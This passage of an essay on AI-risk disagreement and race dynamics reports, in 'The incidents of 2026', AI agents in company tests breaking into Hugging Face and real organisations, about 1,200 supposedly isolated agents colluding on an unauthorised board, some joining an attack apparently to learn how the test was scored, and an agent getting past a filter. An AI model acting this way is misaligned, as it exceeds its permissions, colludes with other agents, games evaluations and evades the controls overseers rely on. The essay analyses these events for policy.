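*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and causal claims rather than their values, so more evidence could help. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities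 will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about AI companions.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes evidence can end a deadlock, but the method could easily miss the values that matter here. Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. A guest explaining whether AI could kill everyone also has little occasion to mention how much he wants to win the race.

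Some researchers may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and tends to want AGI sooner. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

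Ignorance of the arguments could make people less worried about AI risk, but being unworried could also keep them ignorant, since people who find a worry silly seldom read about it. Only about a tenth of those invited answered the survey, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the arguments thoroughly and hardly changed their minds, so ignorance cannot fully explain why some people are unworried.

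Physicists once settled a similar question by calculation. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the team showed this was improbable, although Teller and some colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. The team could calculate this because they shared a theory of how the atmosphere would behave. AI researchers disagree about how a superintelligence would behave and have no comparable theory to calculate from.

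A single probability can hide this sort of ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others may have one. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and nothing known about the die narrows that range. A developer might similarly know only that the risk of catastrophe is between 1% and 12%. In the model of a ban, that range covers all three games. If the developer's leaders plan around the lowest figure they can defend, they will behave as if they were in a deadlock.

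### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 came close to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September. That month, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot.

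How much these events should change a developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on what it thinks caused them. Suppose its estimate starts at 2%. If it thinks a break-in like July's had a 60% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance in a safe one, its estimate should rise to 3.9%, which takes it out of the deadlock. If it blames careless test design and thinks the chance in a safe world was 50%, its estimate should rise only to 2.4%, which leaves it in the deadlock. LeCun's view that people can manage the dangers step by step with countermeasures also fits a year in which companies detected break-ins and tightened their controls. Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure would leave no second chance, so on his view, surviving a series of minor failures is not reassuring.

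Among company heads, Altman seems to have changed his position most. In 2023 he argued for reaching AGI soon, but in September 2026 he supported a slower pace. Amodei and Musk also supported a slower pace, but they had less to change because their estimates of the risk were already high in 2025. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he still saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Trump continued to play down the danger.

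The calls to slow down thus came mostly from people who already thought the danger was serious, much as the adversarial collaboration would suggest. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the calls, because AI systems had also become much more capable during the year and politicians were putting pressure on the companies. A leader might also have asked for a slower pace because they had come to think a slowdown would achieve more, not because they thought catastrophe was more likely than before.

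### When people have reasons to believe that racing is safe

A person who profits from racing has a motive to conclude that it is safe. He may reach that conclusion without lying, by looking harder for flaws in alarming studies than in reassuring ones, or by spending his time among colleagues who share his view. People who think AI very dangerous may also refuse to work for a frontier company, which leaves the decisions to those who worry less. The Forecasting Research Institute raises motivated reasoning as one possible reason its participants converged so little. It also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

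The high risk estimates from Amodei and Musk count against a simple version of the wishful-thinking explanation, because low estimates would be more convenient for them. But wishful thinking could still affect estimates that interviewers seldom ask about. A company head may be realistic about the average danger and still overestimate how careful his own company is, how likely it is to win, or how much harm a pause would do. Any of these errors can make him prefer racing.

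People who worry about AI risk have motives too. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that if people in AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake. Such motives are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

A deadlock over facts can be as hard to break as one over values when a belief is motivated, because the believer will find a new reason whenever evidence removes the old one. One way to tell a motivated belief from an honest one is to ask a developer in advance which test result would make it support a joint pause. A developer that honestly thinks the risk is low should be able to name one. If it can't, or if it keeps replacing the test after its systems fail, its stated estimate probably isn't the reason it races.

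### Teaching a rival

States have tried to change what their rivals believe. For example, Oye reports that American negotiators at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972, tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. On this theory, neither side will attack if each can still destroy the other after being hit first. A state that accepts it may come to see missile defence as a danger, because it threatens the rival's ability to strike back. Oye does not claim that the attempt worked.

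He also cites the political scientist John Ruggie's work on trade. As liberal economic ideas spread after the Second World War, governments came to see greater benefits in open markets than in mutual protection. Ending a deadlock requires this kind of change in how R compares with P. International bodies can help by gathering information about cause and effect that states had not understood, and states may in time adopt a body's norms as their own. If so, even values can change, though such changes may take longer than the AI race will last.

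A rival has good reason to distrust a competitor's warnings about risk. If the leader in AI says everyone should slow down, the follower may suspect it of protecting its lead, while a follower who says the same seems to be asking for time to catch up. A warning is more credible if both sides run the tests together, or if the side giving it accepts limits that hurt its own position.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

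Learning how capable a rival is can make racers take greater risks, according to a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance by the same amount. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would harm both states. Equally capable states would both gain if both were safer, so the model contains no deadlock.

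A state that learns it is far behind may give up hope of winning and stop cutting corners, which lets the leader be careful too. If the states learn that they are close, both sacrifice safety to get ahead. When even the smallest lead decides the race and the states are bitter enemies (0.9 on the paper's scale of 0 to 1), a leader with a capability advantage of 0.9 chooses complete safety. With an advantage of 0.45 it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and with 0.09 it accepts a 90% chance.

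Overall, the race is safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when they are secret, unless a small lead greatly raises a state's chance of winning. In one of the paper's simulations, secrecy becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning. The race is safest when states don't know even their own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it.

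The Cold War has examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so honest figures might have prevented much of that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in 1957, the Americans, who were only a few months behind, sped up their own work.

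Evidence about danger works differently in the model. If states come to regard a disaster as worse, expected safety rises or stays the same, however much they know about each other. In practice, evidence about danger often arrives with evidence about capability. METR's account of the July break-in gave rivals evidence that such agents are hard to control, but it also showed how much OpenAI's agents could do. A close competitor might respond to the evidence of capability by speeding up. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting that a system had escaped its controls and which safeguards had failed, without publishing how well the system performed.
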